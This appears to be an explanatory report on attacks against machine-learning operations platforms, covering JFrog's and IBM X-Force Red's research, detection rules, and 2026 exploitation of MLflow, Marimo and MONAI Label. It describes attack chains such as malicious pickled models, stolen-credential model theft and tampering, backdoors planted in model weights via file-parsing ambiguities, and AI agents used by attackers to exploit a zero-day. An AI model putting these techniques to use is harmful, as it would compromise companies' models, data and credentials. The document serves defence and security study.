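JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), the written version of its talk at Black Hat USA that August, covers six popular open-source platforms. The research led to more than 20 officially numbered vulnerabilities. Some of the other dangers JFrog described have no number or patch because they come from what the platforms are for. Platforms that train models have to run their users' code, and those that serve models (run them to answer requests from other programs) have to load the models users upload. With many file formats, loading a model can run code hidden in the file, so anyone allowed to upload a model can run code on the server.

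Datasets can carry the same risk. Hugging Face's library for loading them used to automatically run a Python script stored beside the data. Version 2.20.0, released around June 2024, runs such scripts only if the user allows it. JFrog found no other dataset library that ran scripts automatically.

Jupyter, the most common notebook software, displays a program's output in the browser, and that output can include JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. This JavaScript is not isolated from the rest of the notebook page, which can create and run Python code. A flaw that lets an attacker insert JavaScript into the page can therefore give them control of the machine that hosts the notebook, though the same kind of flaw is often fairly minor elsewhere.

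JFrog found a flaw of this kind in MLflow. An MLflow "recipe" is a settings file in a format that should be harmless, but a malicious one could put JavaScript into the notebook's output. MLflow's developers could fix that bug, but Jupyter would still lack the barrier, so JFrog released XSSGuard, a free extension that isolates the output.

### Missing logins and shared containers

By default, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow let anyone who could reach them over the network run code. Their developers expected users to keep the platform on a trusted network or add their own login system. JFrog thought few users would do either, since people who install a platform on an internal network tend to assume that the platform controls access.

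JFrog treated missing logins as software flaws, but developers don't always agree. Ray, a system that spreads computing jobs across many machines, accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it. Its maintainers disputed the vulnerability report because their documentation said Ray should run only on a strictly controlled network. Google had defended TensorFlow in much the same way. By the time JFrog wrote, the security company Oligo had found attackers exploiting the missing login on thousands of Ray servers. In a later campaign, which Oligo reported in November 2025, attackers used Ray's job scheduling to spread from machine to machine.

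When a malicious model runs, the platform's design affects how far the attacker can go. JFrog compared two platforms that serve models from containers. In KServe, the container that loaded the malicious model was well isolated, and JFrog couldn't reach other models or datasets from it. An attacker would have needed a second flaw, such as one in the Linux kernel, to escape the container. Seldon Core put all its models in the same container, so a malicious model could copy the others to an outside server or change the answers they gave users.

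JFrog expected many more flaws, because the platforms were new and AI experts are rarely security experts. It counted 38 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities in MLflow over two years, far more than in Jenkins, an older system for automating software builds. The difference suggests that MLflow is less secure, but the number of reported flaws also depends on how many people are looking for them.

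### How one model could infect a registry

JFrog also described how an attacker could combine these weaknesses. When a data scientist loads a malicious model from a public hub, the attacker gains control of the data scientist's computer and uses it to reach the company's model registry. The registry may not require a login, or the computer may hold a saved password for it, as a data scientist's computer often would. Otherwise, the attacker can look for a flaw in the registry's software.

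With write access to the registry, the attacker adds hidden code to every model in it. Employees and servers routinely fetch the latest version of a model, and each machine that does so runs the code. Some of those machines may have access to other systems, so the infection can keep spreading. The employees have no reason to be suspicious, because the models come from their company's approved registry.

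This scenario is hypothetical and depends on the company using model formats that can run code. JFrog advised companies to allow only formats such as Safetensors, turn on authentication, disable platform features they don't need, and run the rest in separate containers.

An attacker can also change what a model does without adding code to take over a machine. In the DEF CON 32 talk on "incubated" exploits, Suha Sabi Hussain of Trail of Bits showed how bugs in how tools read model files can help an attacker plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor works normally until it receives an input containing the attacker's chosen trigger. Two tools may read the same ambiguous file differently, so a company could inspect one model and deploy another. Banning formats that run code wouldn't rule out backdoors, because an attacker can create one by changing the weights alone.

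### Attacks with stolen logins

In JFrog's scenario, the attacker gets in through a malicious model. In January 2025, Hawkins and Thompson of IBM's X-Force Red, a team that attacks clients' systems with permission, studied attackers who already have a valid login. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, they cited Wood and Walker's Black Hat Asia talk as earlier work on running code through altered models. They focused on stealing models and training data, and on tampering with that data. They knew of no public research on attacking MLOps platforms with stolen credentials, and found a lack of public rules for detecting such attacks.

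They released MLOKit, a free tool that works with Microsoft's Azure ML, Google's Vertex AI and a smaller platform called BigML. It checks whether a stolen credential works, then lists and downloads the projects, datasets and models that the credential gives access to. The tool uses the same interface as a company's own programs, so it doesn't need a software flaw. BigML's access keys don't expire, so a key left in public code long ago might still work.

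In a later IBM article, *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins extended the research to Amazon SageMaker and MLflow. He and his colleagues had carried out the attacks during authorised tests for clients, though he doesn't say how many there were or how often the attacks succeeded. He reported that environment variables on SageMaker machines often contain credentials for MLflow servers or company data stores. This independently supports Wood's account of what an intruder finds.

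### From a notebook to MLflow

In one of Hawkins's scenarios, an attacker phishes an employee, then gains wider privileges in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts in many company networks. The attacker uses those privileges to reach a data scientist's computer, which holds a login for Azure ML.

In Azure ML, the attacker finds a notebook that sends training results to MLflow. The data scientist has left the MLflow username and password in the notebook as plain text. The attacker uses them to log in to MLflow, looks through the registry and downloads a model. Hawkins's advice includes a way to prevent or detect each of these steps.

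| The attacker's step | Control or detection rule |
|---|---|
| Tricks an employee and enters the network | Security training and multi-factor authentication |
| Takes the Azure ML login from the data scientist's computer | A separate, closely managed account for training systems, and extra monitoring of the computer |
| Opens the notebook | Access only from approved network addresses |
| Reads the MLflow password | A secret manager that supplies passwords when code needs them |
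| Lists the models in MLflow | A log filter that finds searches of the registry |
| Downloads a model | A log filter that finds downloads of model files |

Moving the password out of the notebook looks like the most worthwhile fix, because it takes little effort and removes the easy route from Azure ML to MLflow even if every earlier control has failed. However, an attacker who can run code in the notebook may still be able to get the password from the secret manager.

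The log filters are weaker because they work only if the company turned on the necessary logging when it started the MLflow server, and they also match every engineer who searches for or downloads a model. Hawkins therefore advised sending the logs to a central system that can compare them with other activity. Without that comparison, an investigator would have to wonder, like the one who saw Wood's implant, whether somebody was just doing their job.

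### Changing a model without changing the registry

Hawkins's SageMaker attacks show that a company could prevent nearly everyone from editing its registry and still leave the model files open to change. An attacker could steal a model with only read access to SageMaker and to S3, the Amazon storage service that holds the files. To replace the model with a malicious one, the attacker needed write access to S3 but still only read access to SageMaker.

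He did the same in Azure ML, starting with a data scientist's stolen login. In both cases the model was a pickle file, and the hidden code ran when the company deployed the model. Hawkins recommended restricting access to the storage itself and checking models for tampering, which is the purpose of the signatures Wood suggested in 2023.

The SageMaker detection rules look for a sequence of actions. One rule flags any account that lists the models, views the details of one and downloads files, all from the same network address within 24 hours. A second rule flags possible tampering if the account also uploads files. These rules are more specific than the MLflow filters, but an engineer updating a model could trigger them too.

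Attackers can also reach the training machines through a company's source code. In another of Hawkins's scenarios, an attacker finds an access token on a shared drive and uses it to change a training program. The company's automation fetches the new version and runs it on SageMaker, which gives the attacker control of the machine. Nobody has downloaded a suspicious model, so a model scanner would have nothing to check. Hawkins recommended giving such tokens an expiry date.

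He also wanted companies to treat people who work on training systems as sensitive users, like database administrators. He said their notebooks should run without root access and cloud machines should shut down when nobody needs them. He suggested time limits on running code, although these could interfere with long training jobs.

### The MLflow flaw of August 2026

In August 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in MLflow's webhooks that could expose cloud credentials without a stolen login. These webhooks send a message to a chosen web address when something changes in the model registry. Users can test a webhook by having MLflow contact the address and show them the reply. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the flaw's official record, MLflow fully checked only the original address and then followed any redirect to another. An attacker could therefore make the server contact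 systems inside the company's network and read their replies.

Those systems include the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a machine its settings and often temporary credentials. The service is meant for the machine itself, and the request came from that machine. With the credentials, an attacker could do whatever the company's cloud account allowed the MLflow server to do. That may well include reading or changing stored models, since the server manages them.

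The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* cites MLflow's advisory, which said that the default server offered the webhook functions without a login. A revised description in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) limits the flaw to versions from 3.3.0 and before 3.15.0, which fixed it. It adds that servers with MLflow's built-in authentication turned on required valid credentials. Following JFrog's advice from two years earlier would therefore have blocked attackers without credentials, but not one who had found a password in a notebook.

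MLflow's developers had already tried to secure this feature. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (May 2026) describes older versions that didn't check the webhook's address at all, although an attacker needed a login to exploit this. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could now bypass the protection added in version 3.10.0.

The flaw's official record appeared on 17 August. The security company watchTowr told SecurityWeek that attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving its number. On 19 August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) confirms. US federal agencies had until 2 September to deal with it, according to the copy of CISA's entry on stack.watch, a site that tracks software flaws. CISA also judged that attackers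 could automate the attack, so a small company's server was as easy to find as a large one's.

WatchTowr's evidence came from honeypots, decoy systems that security companies set up to attract attackers. WatchTowr's threat specialist Yordan Ganchev told Cyber Daily that the attackers were trying to extract credentials from cloud-hosted MLflow servers. This is good evidence that the attacks happened and that they were aimed at credentials, but it doesn't show how many companies lost anything.

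### Other attacks in 2026

Attackers were just as quick to exploit Marimo, an open-source alternative to Jupyter. Its built-in terminal didn't check for a login, so a stranger could run commands on the server. The developers disclosed the flaw on 8 April 2026. Paganini (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-39987* that an attack followed 9 hours and 41 minutes later, and that the attacker took credentials in under three minutes. The security company Sysdig recorded the attack on a honeypot, so the credentials didn't give access to a real company's systems. The attacker first used a script to check that the flaw worked, then returned about two minutes later to explore the server manually.

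The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) describes a later attack in which the attacker moved from a Marimo notebook server to a bastion, the gateway that administrators use to reach internal machines. Eight seconds is too little time for a person to read an alert and respond, so the company would have to rely on controls already in place, such as keeping the gateway's credentials off the notebook server.

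Microsoft's security researchers saw attackers collecting credentials from other exposed AI systems. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) describe attacks on systems including LiteLLM, a gateway that passes a company's requests to different AI models. Attackers also set up lasting access to the systems they broke into and used them to mine cryptocurrency.

In November 2026, suspected China-linked hackers broke into a university server through MONAI Label, a tool for marking up medical images to train AI models. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), the hackers' AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in the tool and used it to gain root access. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw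 to its catalogue. MONAI Label's developers had not yet released a fixed version, so users couldn't protect themselves by updating.
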